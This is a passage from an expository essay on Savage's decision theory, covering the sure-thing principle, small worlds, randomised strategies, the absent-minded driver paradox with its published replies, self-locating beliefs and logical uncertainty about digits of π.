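where x₁, …, xₙ are the possible observations and EU(m | x) is the expected utility of move m, calculated with her probabilities given x. Each move appears in only one term of this sum. She can therefore find the best strategy by finding the best move for each observation separately, which is also what she would do if she waited.

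P2 is the axiom that lets her consider each observation separately. After a dry forecast, leaving the umbrella is better than taking it by 0.32, whatever she plans to do after a forecast of rain. If she plans to take it after a forecast of rain, leaving it after a dry one gives 8.32 and taking it gives 8. If she plans to leave it after a forecast of rain, the values are 6 and 5.68. The two strategies in each comparison agree in every state with a forecast of rain, so P2 requires her preference between them not to depend on what they do in those states.

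Savage makes the argument without numbers. Suppose someone will find out whether event B obtains and then choose between acts f and g. Savage treats this as one choice among four acts: f throughout, g throughout, f in B and g elsewhere, or g in B and f elsewhere. He shows that some best act among the four agrees with g in B if and only if she ranks g at least as high as f given B. Asking what she will choose if she learns B therefore amounts to asking which of the four she prefers now.

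A person who violates P2 may plan one choice in advance and make a different one when the time comes. In Ellsberg's experiment, many people would rather bet on red than on green when blue pays nothing, but would rather bet on green when blue pays $100 whichever they choose. Suppose such a person will learn whether the ball is blue before she has to choose between red and green. If it isn't blue, she plans to choose red in the case where blue pays nothing and green in the case where blue pays $100. But once she learns that the ball isn't blue, both cases offer her the same prizes on the same remaining colours. If she considers only those, she makes the same choice in both cases and departs from one of her plans. She could keep to both plans by remembering what blue would have paid, but then her choice no longer depends only on the prizes she can still win.

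P2 concerns preferences at one time, so it isn't enough by itself. Someone's preferences after an observation must also match her earlier preferences conditional on that observation. Suppose that after a dry forecast the commuter remembers her last soaking and gives rain a probability of 0.3 instead of 1/7. Leaving the umbrella now seems worth only 7, so she takes it. By her earlier probabilities, this habit reduces the value of her choices from 8.32 to 8, which is what she would get without the forecast.

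She must also remember what she has learned and done. An *information set* is a group of decision points that she can't tell apart. Piccione and Rubinstein say a problem has *perfect recall* if all the points in any information set follow the same sequence of earlier information sets and moves, so she has forgotten nothing that would distinguish them. They call a strategy *time consistent* if, at every information set she reaches by following it, no other strategy for the rest of the problem has a higher expected payoff. They describe it as well known that in any problem with perfect recall, the optimal strategies are exactly the time-consistent ones. The two can come apart for a forgetful agent, such as the driver who can't tell two intersections apart.

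### One choice for a whole life

If a plan for tomorrow morning can be one act, so can a plan for the rest of someone's life. Savage accepts this as an ideal and sums it up in the proverb "Look before you leap". A person who took the principle to its logical extreme would consider every possible policy for the rest of her life, in full detail, and choose one now. Savage contrasts this with the proverb "You can cross that bridge when you come to it."

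Savage calls the extreme version "utterly ridiculous", because no human being could do anything remotely like it. We couldn't even plan a picnic or play a game of chess this way, he says. But he makes it the subject of his theory, because he argues that people who leave some decisions for later do so by limiting their attention to a world small enough for them to plan in advance. He can't state general rules for choosing such a *small world*, and thinks the choice may be a matter of judgement and experience.

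Later in the book, Savage describes small worlds in terms of the "grand world" of the whole-life decision. Each state of the small world is an event in the grand world, since it leaves many things open, and each consequence is an act in the grand world, since what follows from it is still uncertain. For example, Jones is deciding whether to buy a convertible. Owning it is a consequence in the small world, but how good it is depends on whether he gets the long holiday he hopes for in a warm part of the country, whether someone in his family falls ill, and what he does later. Savage remarks that a prize is, strictly speaking, an opportunity to choose among further acts, and suggests letting the best of these stand for the prize. The consequences in a small world can therefore contain strategies.

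This can distort the probabilities we infer from someone's choices. Suppose Jones gives the holiday a probability of 0.5. Compared with having no car, the convertible is worth 9 more to him if he gets the holiday and 1 more if he doesn't. These numbers are invented. We offer him lottery tickets whose only possible prizes are the convertible and nothing. Let g be getting nothing, h getting the convertible, and E(h − g) the expected difference in value between them. Savage shows that the probability we would infer for an event B is

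Q(B) = P(B) · E(h − g | B) / E(h − g),

which for the holiday is 0.5 × 9/5 = 0.9. If we add enough coin tosses to satisfy P6, Jones's preferences among tickets satisfy all seven postulates, and the theorem yields 0.9 as his unique probability. Savage calls a small world like this a *pseudo-microcosm*, and reserves *microcosm* for one whose probabilities match those of the grand world. The utilities match in both, which he found somewhat surprising.

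The probabilities match if the expected difference in value between the prizes is the same given any event as it is overall. This is plausible when the events are draws of numbered tickets from a drum, because the numbers have nothing to do with how much Jones would enjoy a car. Savage thought people were unlikely to be misled by a pseudo-microcosm. But he admitted that checking the condition means taking the grand world much too seriously, and that his failure to find a practical test was a reason for caution.

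### Binmore's reading

The economist Ken Binmore emphasizes the restriction much more. In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017), he reports that Savage considered any use of the theory outside small worlds "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous". He complains that later writers nevertheless treat the theory as the rational way to make every decision.

He explains the restriction by an account of where probabilities come from. In this account, a person starts with gut feelings. For each possible course of events, she asks what probabilities she would have after experiencing it. Her answers will probably be inconsistent, so she adjusts them, giving more weight to those she is more confident in, until they all follow from a single set of initial probabilities. After that, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, is only book-keeping that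 saves her from remembering all her answers. This would explain why planning ahead and choosing on the spot agree in a small world, since she has already consulted her future judgements in making the plan.

In a large world an agent can't consider every course of events, so she may observe something that her set of states left out and for which her strategy has no move. Binmore thinks that she may then reasonably rethink her earlier probabilities instead of updating them by Bayes' rule. That seems right, and it means that an agent with a perfect memory can still have good reason to depart from her plan.

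Binmore's reading goes further than the passage he cites. In that passage, Savage applies the two phrases to carrying "Look before you leap" to extremes, because the task is far beyond human abilities. He doesn't describe the adjustment of gut feelings there, and Binmore supports that part with Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's summary of Savage's views. Savage also says that the idea of a single decision about how to live has guided his whole argument. He seems to have thought the theory correct as an ideal for the grand world, but usable only in small worlds.

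Binmore and Savage also differ over games. *Making decisions in large worlds* defines a world as small if you can always plan your decisions in advance, and large if you have to leave some until they arise. Binmore says a game is a small world in Savage's sense almost by definition. But Savage uses chess as an example of something nobody can plan completely, even after reducing the states and acts as far as is reasonable. The rules of chess determine the result of every pair of strategies, so a chess strategy meets the formal definition of an act once the states specify how the opponent would play, but a player still can't write one out, let alone compare them all.

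### Randomised strategies

The strategies so far are *pure*: they fix a single move for each situation. A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over pure strategies. The agent randomises once, at the start, and then follows whichever pure strategy comes up. With a *behavioural strategy*, the agent randomises separately each time she has to move. For example, suppose someone goes out on two days and uses a mixed strategy, tossing one coin to decide whether to take an umbrella on both days or neither. She will never take it on just one day. If she instead uses a behavioural strategy and tosses a coin each morning, she will take it on just one day half the time.

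Suppose our commuter ignores the forecast and tosses a fair coin to decide whether to take her umbrella. If it rains, she is equally likely to stay dry with an umbrella or get wet. Her strategy therefore gives a lottery in that state, but Savage's definition of an act requires a single consequence in each state.

It matters whether the theory can accommodate these strategies, because randomising sometimes helps. Piccione and Rubinstein note that an agent who maximises expected utility can never strictly prefer a mixed strategy to every pure one, because its value is an average of theirs. The coin toss, for example, is worth 7, halfway between the 8 for always taking the umbrella and the 6 for never taking it. Piccione and Rubinstein also prove that for any behavioural strategy there is a pure strategy at least as good, provided that the agent never passes through the same information set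 twice in one run. A forgetful agent may pass through the same one twice, and can then gain by randomising.

One repair is to put the random device into the state. We replace each of the commuter's four states with two, one in which the coin lands heads and one in which it lands tails. She observes the coin, so "take the umbrella if the coin lands heads" is now an ordinary pure strategy, with one consequence in each of the eight states. A behavioural strategy needs a separate toss for each occasion, so the state must list the result of every toss.

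The coin landing heads is now an event like any other, and Savage's theorem derives the probabilities of events from the agent's preferences. The seven postulates don't require her probability of heads to be one half. Unless it is, "take the umbrella if the coin lands heads" is not the strategy we started with, which was "take the umbrella with probability one half". We could add that probability to the theorem as an assumption, but if we are willing to assume some of her probabilities, we might as well assume her utilities too, and then it is unclear why we need a theorem that derives them.

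A defender of the repair can reply that we can describe a device as fair without using numbers, as long as the agent's information about its faces is symmetrical, so that she has no reason to expect one more than another. In Savage's terms, she is indifferent between winning ten dollars on heads and on tails, so each has a probability of one half. Similarly, indifference among the six faces of a die gives each a probability of 1/6, and a long series of tosses can approximate any other probability.

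This answers much of the objection, since her indifference is a fact about her preferences, not a probability we have supplied. But it is not enough that she considers heads and tails equally likely. Suppose the commuter gives heads a probability of one half, but is also certain that the coin lands heads whenever it is going to rain. Heads and rain together then have a probability of 0.4, heads and dry weather 0.1, and tails and dry weather 0.5. Taking the umbrella on heads is now worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9 instead of 7, because she leaves it behind only when she is certain the weather will be dry. To rule this out, she must also be indifferent between the two bets given rain and given dry weather. Most people are indifferent in this way about real coins, but someone who isn't can still satisfy all of Savage's postulates.

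A 1963 theory by the statistician Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann allows another repair. Its acts are functions from states to lotteries instead of consequences. Tossing a coin to decide whether to take the umbrella is such an act. In each state with rain, it gives an even chance of getting wet or staying dry with an umbrella. The act's expected utility is the average value of its lotteries, weighted by the probabilities of the states. Anscombe and Aumann compare the lotteries to spins of a roulette wheel, whose chances everyone knows, and the states to the results of a horse race, whose probabilities we want to discover.

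Their theory also lets us use less detailed states. If the only states are rain and dry, following the forecast gives a lottery in each. In rain, the commuter has a 0.8 chance of staying dry with an umbrella and a 0.2 chance of getting wet, so the lottery is worth 6.4. In dry weather, she has a 0.8 chance of carrying nothing and a 0.2 chance of carrying an umbrella, so the lottery is worth 9.6. The strategy is worth 0.4 × 6.4 + 0.6 × 9.6 = 8.32, as before.

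Anscombe and Aumann's proof is much simpler than Savage's and works with finitely many states, because the lotteries provide the fine gradations for which Savage needed P6. However, they take the probabilities in the lotteries as given and derive only the probabilities of the states. This seems a minor limitation for the commuter, who already accepts that the coin is fair and wants to know how likely she thinks rain is. Savage wanted to derive her confidence in the coin from her preferences too. Anscombe and Aumann also keep some of his most demanding assumptions. The agent must still rank lotteries in the same way in every state, and must have preferences about every function from states to lotteries, including one that keeps her dry in the rain without an umbrella.

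## The absent-minded driver

A forgetful agent may have good reason to depart from the plan that was best at the start. The standard example, from Piccione and Rubinstein, is a man in a bar planning his drive home. To get home, which has utility 4, he must leave the highway at the second intersection. If he leaves at the first, he ends up in a disastrous area, with utility 0. If he passes both, he can't turn back and spends the night at a motel, with utility 1. The intersections look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another. He knows all this at the bar, and he has no device for keeping count.

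Both intersections belong to one information set, and the driver may pass through it twice on the same trip. Piccione and Rubinstein call this *absentmindedness*, though a bad memory is only one possible cause. A driver who has to leave at the 17th intersection might perfectly remember every one he has passed and still be unable to work out that this is the 17th. An organisation is in a similar position if it must give the same instruction to several employees who act at different times and can't communicate.

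### The best plan

No strategy lets the driver continue at the first intersection and exit at the second. If he can't randomise, the best he can do is continue at every intersection and sleep at the motel, which is worth 1, because his only other option is to exit at every intersection, which is worth 0.

Randomising helps. Let p be the probability that he continues, with a fresh random choice at each intersection. He reaches the motel with probability p² and home with probability p(1 − p), so the strategy is worth

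EU(p) = p² + 4p(1 − p) = 4p − 3p².

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. The best plan is therefore to continue with probability 2/3, which gives an expected payoff of 4/3. Tossing a fair coin at each intersection gives 5/4.

### Second thoughts on the road

Suppose first that he can't randomise and has planned to continue. He is certain to pass both intersections, so when he reaches one, it seems reasonable to assign a probability of 1/2 to being at each. Exiting now looks worth 2 and continuing 1, so he wants to change his plan, although his preferences are the same and he always knew that he would reach an intersection. But if he infers that he would also have exited at the first intersection, then he must be at the first one now, and he should continue.

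The conflict remains if he can randomise. Every trip reaches the first intersection and, over many trips, a fraction p reach the second, so 1/(1 + p) of his visits to intersections are to the first. Piccione and Rubinstein call his beliefs *consistent* if they match these frequencies. Under the best plan, he should assign probability 3/5 to being at the first intersection.

Now let him reconsider, and continue with some new probability q here and at any later intersection. He expects

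(3/5)(4q − 3q²) + (2/5)(q + 4(1 − q)).

Keeping to q = 2/3 gives 8/5, but q = 1/3 gives 9/5, so he would rather switch. If his plan is to continue with probability p, the best new probability is q = (4 − 3p)/6. He has no reason to change his plan only if q = p, which happens at p = 4/9. The only time-consistent strategy is therefore to exit with probability 5/9. At the start of the trip, the expected payoff of this strategy is 32/27, or about 1.19, which is less than he would get by tossing a fair coin at each intersection.

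In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) reply to their critics by restating the conflict with a computer program. At each intersection, the program calculates the driver's strategy and then gives him the option of replacing the program, for the rest of the trip, with an instruction to continue with a different probability. Suppose the program recommends continuing with probability 2/3, and the replacement probability is 1/3. If the driver believes that he declined the replacement at any earlier intersection, he should now accept it, because his expected payoff is 9/5 if he accepts and 8/5 if he declines.

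But a driver who accepts whenever he gets this offer accepts it at the first intersection, so he continues with probability 1/3 throughout the trip, which has an expected payoff of only 1. To get 9/5, he has to assume that he accepts the offer now but declined it in a situation he can't distinguish from this one. Much of the dispute is about whether he may assume that.

### Why an intersection is not a state

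We can try to put the driver's problem into one of Savage's tables, with the intersections as states:

| Move | First intersection | Second intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Exit | 0 | 4 |
| Continue | 4 or 1, depending on his next move | 1 |

Continuing at the first intersection has no single consequence, so "continue" is not a function from these states to consequences.

Replacing the moves with whole strategies makes the problem worse. "Always exit" has a clear result at the first intersection, but a driver who follows it never reaches the second, so it has no consequence there. We could put 4 in that cell, as what he would get if he somehow found himself there. But if we then gave the second intersection any positive probability, the strategy's expected payoff would include a chance of getting home, which the strategy can never achieve.

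Act-independence also fails, because the probability that the driver is at the second intersection depends on his strategy. That probability is p/(1 + p), which is 0 if he always exits, 2/5 under the best plan and 1/2 if he always continues. Piccione and Rubinstein therefore suggest that one resolution would be to give up maximising expected utility at an information set like this.

Milano and Perea (2023), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, add that the two states are not mutually exclusive, because one trip can include both. Under the best plan, the probability of reaching the first intersection is 1 and the probability of reaching the second is 2/3. These add up to 5/3, but the probabilities of Savage's states cannot add up to more than 1.

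### A coin at each intersection

Each strategy does have definite consequences in each state if we evaluate it from the start of the trip and include the results of the random devices in the state. Suppose that before the driver sets off, someone tosses a coin at each intersection and leaves it there under a cover. The tosses are independent, and each coin lands heads with probability 2/3. The driver lifts the cover at every intersection he reaches. A state gives the results of both coins, even though he may never see the second.

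| First coin, second coin | Probability | Always exit | Always continue | Continue on heads | Continue on tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 4/9 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Heads, tails | 2/9 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Tails, heads | 2/9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Tails, tails | 1/9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Expected utility** | | **0** | **1** | **4/3** | **1** |

"Continue on heads" is again the best plan, with the same value of 4/3. His decisions don't change how the coins have landed. The table also has no row or column for being at the second intersection, so he can choose a strategy without assigning a probability to being there.

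Wei Dai's post *The Absent-Minded Driver* does the same with a short computer program. The driver's strategy receives a random string at each intersection, and the best strategy exits on a third of the possible strings. Dai uses this to illustrate updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the policy that is best as judged at the outset and does not revise it based on where he might now be.

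The coins' independence matters. If the driver were sure that they had landed differently, with either order equally likely, "continue on heads" would take him home half the time and be worth 2, because the coins would help him tell the intersections apart.

### Are strategies the real acts?

In the 2014 discussion of his posts, Manfred claimed that in the driver's problem, strategies are what have the properties Savage requires of acts. On this view, an act is whatever takes each state to a consequence, even if English wouldn't call it an action, and here that is a whole strategy. A critic asked what "always turn right" would return in the state "I'm at the second intersection". Manfred replied that changing what counts as an act probably means changing what counts as a state too, and that the starting position and a description of the game would be enough for a state.

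But he admitted that he wasn't sure what would justify excluding the intersections as states, even though using them leads to the wrong answer. He guessed that they violate the axiom that requires constant acts.

None of Savage's seven postulates excludes the intersections as states, because act-independence is not one of them. The intersections fail to qualify earlier, when we draw up the table. Manfred's guess about constant acts is right in that neither move has the same consequence at both intersections. But none of the three acts in Savage's omelette table is constant either, and "good" and "rotten" are still accepted as states.

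His suggested state also leaves out the coins, without which "continue with probability 2/3" gives only a lottery.

With the coins included, how do the strategies compare with the conditions that Savage's theorem places on acts?

| Condition | Do the driver's four strategies meet it? |
|---|---|
| One consequence in each state | yes |
| Choosing one does not affect the state | yes |
| Consequences are complete and keep their value in every state | yes |
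| He can rank any two | yes |
| Any two can be cut along an event and joined | no |
| Two constant acts that are not equally good | yes |
| Events divide finely enough | not with four states |

"Always exit" and "always continue" are constant acts, giving 0 and 1 respectively in every state. Gaifman and Liu's version of the theorem requires only two such acts. Savage's own derivation of utility would also need an act that gets the driver home in every state, and the driver has no strategy that does this.

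Cutting and joining two of the driver's plans can produce a function he can't carry out. One such function follows "continue on heads" if the first coin lands heads and "continue on tails" if it lands tails. It gives 4 when the coins differ and 1 when they match, so it is worth 7/3, far more than the best plan. He can't carry it out because he would have to continue after seeing tails at the first intersection but exit after seeing tails at the second if the first coin had landed heads, and he can't tell the intersections apart.

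For the last condition, we could leave a long series of coins at each intersection, and an endless series would supply infinitely many states, but the joining problem would remain.

Manfred is therefore right that strategies, not moves, are functions from states to consequences here. The first three conditions are also enough to calculate the best strategy, since the problem supplies the utilities and the weighting of the coins. But he also made the stronger claim that Savage's theorem works on the strategies. Using the theorem to derive probabilities and utilities from the driver's preferences would require the driver to rank many functions that none of his strategies can produce, as it did for the cook.

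Milano and Perea construct a different Savage-style table. Their states specify where the driver is absent-minded, which here means that he drives past an exit without noticing it.

| Plan | Nowhere | First exit only | Second exit only | Both exits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Continue | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Leaving is better if 4P(first only) + P(both) is greater than 1. If he notices an exit, he can rule out the state in which he misses both. Both plans have the same consequence in that state, so by the sure-thing principle his preference doesn't change. Every plan is an act, the states do not depend on his choice, and the conflict between planning and acting disappears, though partly because the problem has changed. Piccione and Rubinstein's driver notices every intersection and chooses at each one. Milano and Perea acknowledge that this is a reformulation and offer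 a second model for the original story.

### Changing only the present move

*The Absent-Minded Driver* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) is one of several replies published alongside Piccione and Rubinstein's paper. Aumann, Hart and Perry call the example "provocative and worth having" but deny that it contains a paradox. In their view, a driver at one intersection can determine only what he does there. He knows that the same reasoning will apply at the other intersection, but he can't control his action at that one. He can coordinate his moves only at the planning stage.

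This supplies the missing entry in the table of moves. If he continues at the first intersection and then follows the plan, he has a 2/3 chance of the motel and a 1/3 chance of home, which is worth 2. With a probability of 3/5 that he is at the first intersection, his present moves are worth

exit: (3/5) × 0 + (2/5) × 4 = 8/5
continue: (3/5) × 2 + (2/5) × 1 = 8/5.

He is indifferent, so he has no reason to depart from the plan.

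The two values agree because we found the best plan by setting the slope of the expected payoff to zero. Raising p slightly makes him continue a little more often at each intersection. Continuing is better than exiting by 4 − 3p at the first intersection, which he always reaches, and worse by 3 at the second, which he reaches with probability p. The slope is therefore 4 − 3p − 3p = 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. His beliefs at an intersection weight the same two differences in the ratio 1 to p, so the weighted differences also cancel at p = 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein prove more generally that a decision-maker who follows an optimal strategy and has consistent beliefs cannot gain by changing only the present move.

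The general result depends on how we describe what the driver can tell apart. Suppose he would recognise the first intersection, but at the second would not know which one he had reached. Then his information does not sort the intersections into separate groups. Board's *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* allows information of this general type and constructs a case where the best plan fails the test.

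Bad plans can also pass the test. Suppose someone puts his passport in the left or the right drawer, forgets which, and later has time to open only one. Finding it in the right drawer is worth 2, finding it in the left is worth 1, and not finding it is worth 0. (The numbers are invented, but Piccione and Rubinstein have an example with this structure.) Planning to use the left drawer both times passes the test, because changing either move alone leaves him without a passport. Yet using the right drawer both times would be twice as good. Dai adds that if the driver can't randomise, neither of his strategies passes the test, even though continuing is clearly the better plan. Dai asks why the driver shouldn't just remember the plan he made at the start, or work it out again at each intersection, and carry it out.

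Piccione and Rubinstein object to the test's assumption that someone can change his mind once without taking this as evidence about what he will do when he meets an identical situation later. Aumann and colleagues had called control over a future move a "mysterious psychic process". Piccione and Rubinstein reply that it would take an equally mysterious process to persuade someone that his change of mind is a single exception.

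The disagreement is partly about which kind of act-independence to require. Milano and Perea think Aumann and colleagues' approach still violates it. The approach does violate the evidential version, because a driver who exits here would probably have exited at an earlier intersection, so his exiting is evidence that he is at the first one. But it satisfies the causal version if we hold the rest of the plan fixed, since his present move can't cause him to be at one intersection rather than the other.

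### Other replies

In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, Gilboa (1997) replaces the driver with two agents. A random choice determines which of them acts at the first intersection, and neither knows whether he is first or second. Each treats the other's behaviour as given. If the other agent continues with probability p, then exiting is worth (1/2) × 4p = 2p, since it gets them home only if this agent is second and the other has continued. Continuing is worth (1/2)(4 − 3p) + (1/2)p = 2 − p. The two values are equal at p = 2/3, so in the only equilibrium where both agents behave alike, each continues with probability 2/3, as in the driver's best plan. Each agent acts at most once, and Milano and Perea accept that the states each one faces are independent of his own act.

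In another equilibrium, one agent always exits and the other always continues. It is worth 2, the same as the coins that always land differently, and no strategy of the original driver can achieve it. Piccione and Rubinstein object that nobody would think of the drive home as a game between two selves, each taking the other's choice as given. They say Gilboa's model excludes by definition the possibility that the driver controls what he does at a later intersection.

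Pierpaolo Battigalli allows the driver to change a little more. When the driver reconsiders, he can choose his present move and his moves at information sets that the original plan would never reach. He can't revise what he will do at an information set the plan does reach, because he can't tell his later self that the plan has changed. This also recovers the best plan. Piccione and Rubinstein answer that people can sometimes communicate orders when they can't communicate information. For example, an officer in the field may be unable to describe the enemy's position to the artillery but still able to signal whether to fire.

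The computer scientist Joseph Halpern supposes that a driver who reviews his plan believes he is at the first intersection. His problem is then the same as it was at the bar, so he again continues with probability 2/3. One might defend this by saying that a driver who discovers a reason to change his plan is at the first intersection, since he would discover any such reason at the first opportunity. Piccione and Rubinstein ask why he shouldn't then also infer something from finding no reason to change it. A driver who is content with his plan may be at the second intersection.

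Barton Lipman describes an assumption opposite to Aumann's, that the driver will later follow whatever strategy he picks now. The only strategy consistent with this is to exit with probability 5/9. Lipman denies that there is one true way to model how a forgetful agent sees his situation. He and Ken Binmore both give arguments for strategies other than the one that is best at the start. Binmore thinks the right way to proceed will stay mysterious until there are satisfactory models of the players as algorithms. Piccione and Rubinstein agree, and decline to choose between the answers. But they are less neutral about the intersection than they sound, because they call commitment to the best plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior".

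### Beliefs about where one is

The probability of 3/5 is a *self-locating belief*, a belief about where or when one is rather than about what the world is like. Such beliefs are controversial even when no choice affects them. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, a fair coin determines whether someone is woken once (heads) or twice (tails), and she can't remember the first waking at the second. *Thirders* think she should give heads a probability of 1/3 when she wakes, because a third of such wakings follow heads. *Halfers* keep to 1/2, because she always knew that she would wake.

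The thirder and halfer rules both extend to other problems. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) defines *generalised thirding* as giving each decision point a probability equal to its chance of being reached, divided by the expected number of visits to its information set. The driver's best plan is to continue at each intersection with probability p = 2/3, so a generalised thirder gives the first intersection a probability of 1/(1 + p) = 3/5. A generalised halfer instead starts with the probability of each complete trip and divides it equally among the intersections on that trip. The driver exits at the first intersection with probability 1/3 and reaches both with probability 2/3, so the halfer gives the first a probability of 1/3 + (1/2)(2/3) = 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein find both rules reasonable.

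Thirding gives the right prices for bets that someone offers at every intersection. In *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), Aumann, Hart and Perry describe a passenger with a 1/2 chance of continuing at each of two intersections. A $30 ticket pays $100 if he reaches the end of the road. At the start, his chance of reaching it is 1/4, so a ticket is a bad buy. At an intersection, a thirder puts his chance at (2/3)(1/4) + (1/3)(1/2) = 1/3, and buys. Buying at every intersection has an expected profit of $5, because he loses $30 with probability 1/2, loses $60 with probability 1/4 and gains $140 with probability 1/4.

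A belief rule doesn't determine what to do until we combine it with a decision rule. A causal decision theorist varies only the present move. An evidential decision theorist treats her choice as evidence that she makes the same choice at every similar point, and adjusts her beliefs about where she is accordingly. The driver then has four ways to reason, each leading to a probability of continuing:

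| | Causal: only the present move varies | Evidential: all moves vary together |
|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 2/3, worth 4/3 | about 0.53, worth about 1.28 |
| Halfer | about 0.74, worth about 1.32 | 2/3, worth 4/3 |

The values are those from the start of the trip. The thirder who follows evidential theory maximises (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p). A commenter on Dai's post explained that this formula counts a trip twice if it passes both intersections, although the driver receives only one payoff. The resulting p differs from the time-consistent 4/9 because Piccione and Rubinstein's driver holds his belief about his location fixed while he reconsiders his moves.

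*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) has a simpler example of the same double counting, which we can set out as a version of Sleeping Beauty. On each waking, Beauty chooses Left or Right. Left pays 5 if the coin landed heads, and Right pays 2 per waking if it landed tails. Before the experiment, always choosing Left is worth (1/2) × 5 = 2.5 and always choosing Right is worth (1/2) × 2 × 2 = 2. A thirder who follows evidential decision theory calculates (1/3) × 5 = 5/3 for Left and (2/3) × 2 × 2 = 8/3 for Right, so she chooses Right. She counts the second waking twice, because it both raises the probability of tails and doubles the payoff. A causal thirder counts only the current waking's payoff, so she values Right at (2/3) × 2 = 4/3 and correctly chooses Left.

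If Left pays 3 instead, Right is the better plan, by 2 to 1.5. The causal thirder chooses Right, because she values it at 4/3 and Left at 1. The causal halfer ignores the second waking, so she values Left at 1.5 and Right at 1, and chooses Left. The evidential halfer chooses the best plan in both cases and in the driver's problem, but the same paper describes a problem with two information sets in which she chooses a plan worth 4/3 over one worth 2. Of the four pairings, only causal theory with thirding is always compatible with the best plan in problems like the driver's.

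Milano and Perea nevertheless defend 0.53 in their second model. Each state in this model combines a destination with a time. When the driver reaches an intersection, he rules out the state in which he has already taken the first exit. They argue that only someone who updates this way is safe from a *Dutch strategy*, a series of bets that he will accept even though together they guarantee a loss.

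Suppose the driver continues at each intersection with probability 2/3, and when he is at an intersection, he still assigns probability 2/3 to ending up at home or the motel. At the bar, he accepts a bet that pays him 2 if he ends up at either place and costs him 3.5 otherwise. At each intersection, he accepts a bet that costs him 1.25 if he ends up at either place and pays him 3 otherwise. Each bet has a positive expected value by his probabilities, but together they guarantee that he loses 0.5. If he reaches home or the motel, he has made the second bet twice, so he gets 2 − 2.5 = −0.5. If he takes the first exit, he has made it once, so he gets 3 − 3.5 = −0.5. To avoid this guaranteed loss, he must raise his probability at the intersection to 4/5.

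This is a good argument for the thirder's beliefs, which give exactly 4/5, but not for continuing with probability 0.53. Milano and Perea's theorem relates the driver's beliefs at the bar to his beliefs on the road, and it applies equally to a driver who continues with probability 2/3. They also assume that he judges each bet by its own payoff, because he has no control over the bet at the other intersection. If he judged his driving the same way, one move at a time, he would again arrive at 2/3.

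### From drivers to predictors

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, ask how far causal theory with thirding can justify the policy that is best ex ante. They start from the idea that the predictor in Newcomb's problem might work by simulating you. You can't tell whether you are the simulation or the real chooser, so you are in much the same position as the driver. Suppose you give each possibility a probability of 1/2. Taking one box gains $1,000,000 if you are the simulation, because it causes the predictor to fill the box, and loses $1,000 if you are the real chooser. The expected gain is $499,500, so even a causal theorist should take one box.

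To model a predictor who is right 75% of the time, Cooper and colleagues suppose that it runs the simulation only if a fair coin lands tails, and otherwise fills the box at random. The probability of being in the simulation is then 1/3 for thirders and 1/4 for halfers. More complicated dependence may require several simulations, but they also develop a generalised form of thirding that uses none. Under their assumptions, the causal theorist can always accept the plan that is best from the outset by evidential standards, though she may be able to accept others.

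All the methods require that whatever depends on the agent's probabilities varies continuously with them. Cooper and colleagues show that without this requirement, some problems have no reasonable self-locating beliefs that reliably reconcile causal decision theory with the best plan.

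## Bets on mathematical facts

The absent-minded driver's intersections made poor states because his chance of being at each one depended on his choices. The millionth decimal digit of π avoids this problem because it is the same whatever anyone chooses, but the usual set of states can't represent uncertainty about it.

Suppose a ticket pays ten dollars if the digit is even and nothing otherwise. A woman who hasn't calculated the digit thinks even and odd equally likely, and would pay up to five dollars for the ticket. (Assume throughout that she cares only about the expected amount of money.) In Savage's theory, her position is impossible:

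1. Every state in S describes a way the world could be, so every state is logically possible.
2. Logic and arithmetic fix the digit, so it is the same in every logically possible state. The event "the digit is even" is therefore either the whole set S or the empty event.
3. The ticket is the function b with b(s) = $10 if the digit is even in s, and b(s) = $0 if it is odd. If the event is S, then b(s) = $10 in every state. If the event is empty, then b(s) = $0 in every state.
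4. Either way, b is a constant act. Savage counts functions that agree in every state as one act, so buying the ticket is the same act as receiving ten dollars for certain, or else the same act as receiving nothing.

She values a certain ten dollars at ten dollars, a certain nothing at zero, and the ticket at five dollars. In the model, the ticket is the same act as one of the other two, so she has given one act two different values. If the digit is even, the ticket is the same act as a certain ten dollars, so she strictly prefers an act to itself.

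P1 forbids this, but giving up P1 would not help. The model uses a single function for the two offers she sees, so it cannot represent her treating them differently. Changing her probabilities doesn't help either, because S always has probability 1 and the empty event probability 0.

A cook can reasonably treat two ways of cracking an egg as one act when their rows in the table match, because she can see that they match. The woman with the ticket can't see that her rows match until she has calculated the digit.

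*Logical omniscience* is the assumption that an agent knows every logical consequence of what she believes. *Logical uncertainty* is uncertainty about claims that logic or calculation settles but the agent has not worked out. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, gives the example of the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π. Most people would give each of the ten values a probability of about 1/10, although nothing random determines the digit and nobody has proved that the ten digits occur equally often in the long run. Mathematicians have more refined opinions of the same sort. Before trying any divisors, they can reasonably give a large number N a probability of 1/ln N of being prime, which is about 1 in 230 for a number near 10¹⁰⁰.

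### Could the states be more detailed?

One idea is to split the states further, as Savage did when the cook wasn't sure that one rotten egg would spoil an omelette. *サヴェジ氏が指摘している個人的確率に関する幾つかの難点について* (園, 2001) quotes a 1967 article in which a state is "a possible list of answers to all questions that might be pertinent". We could add "Is the millionth digit of π even?" to those questions.

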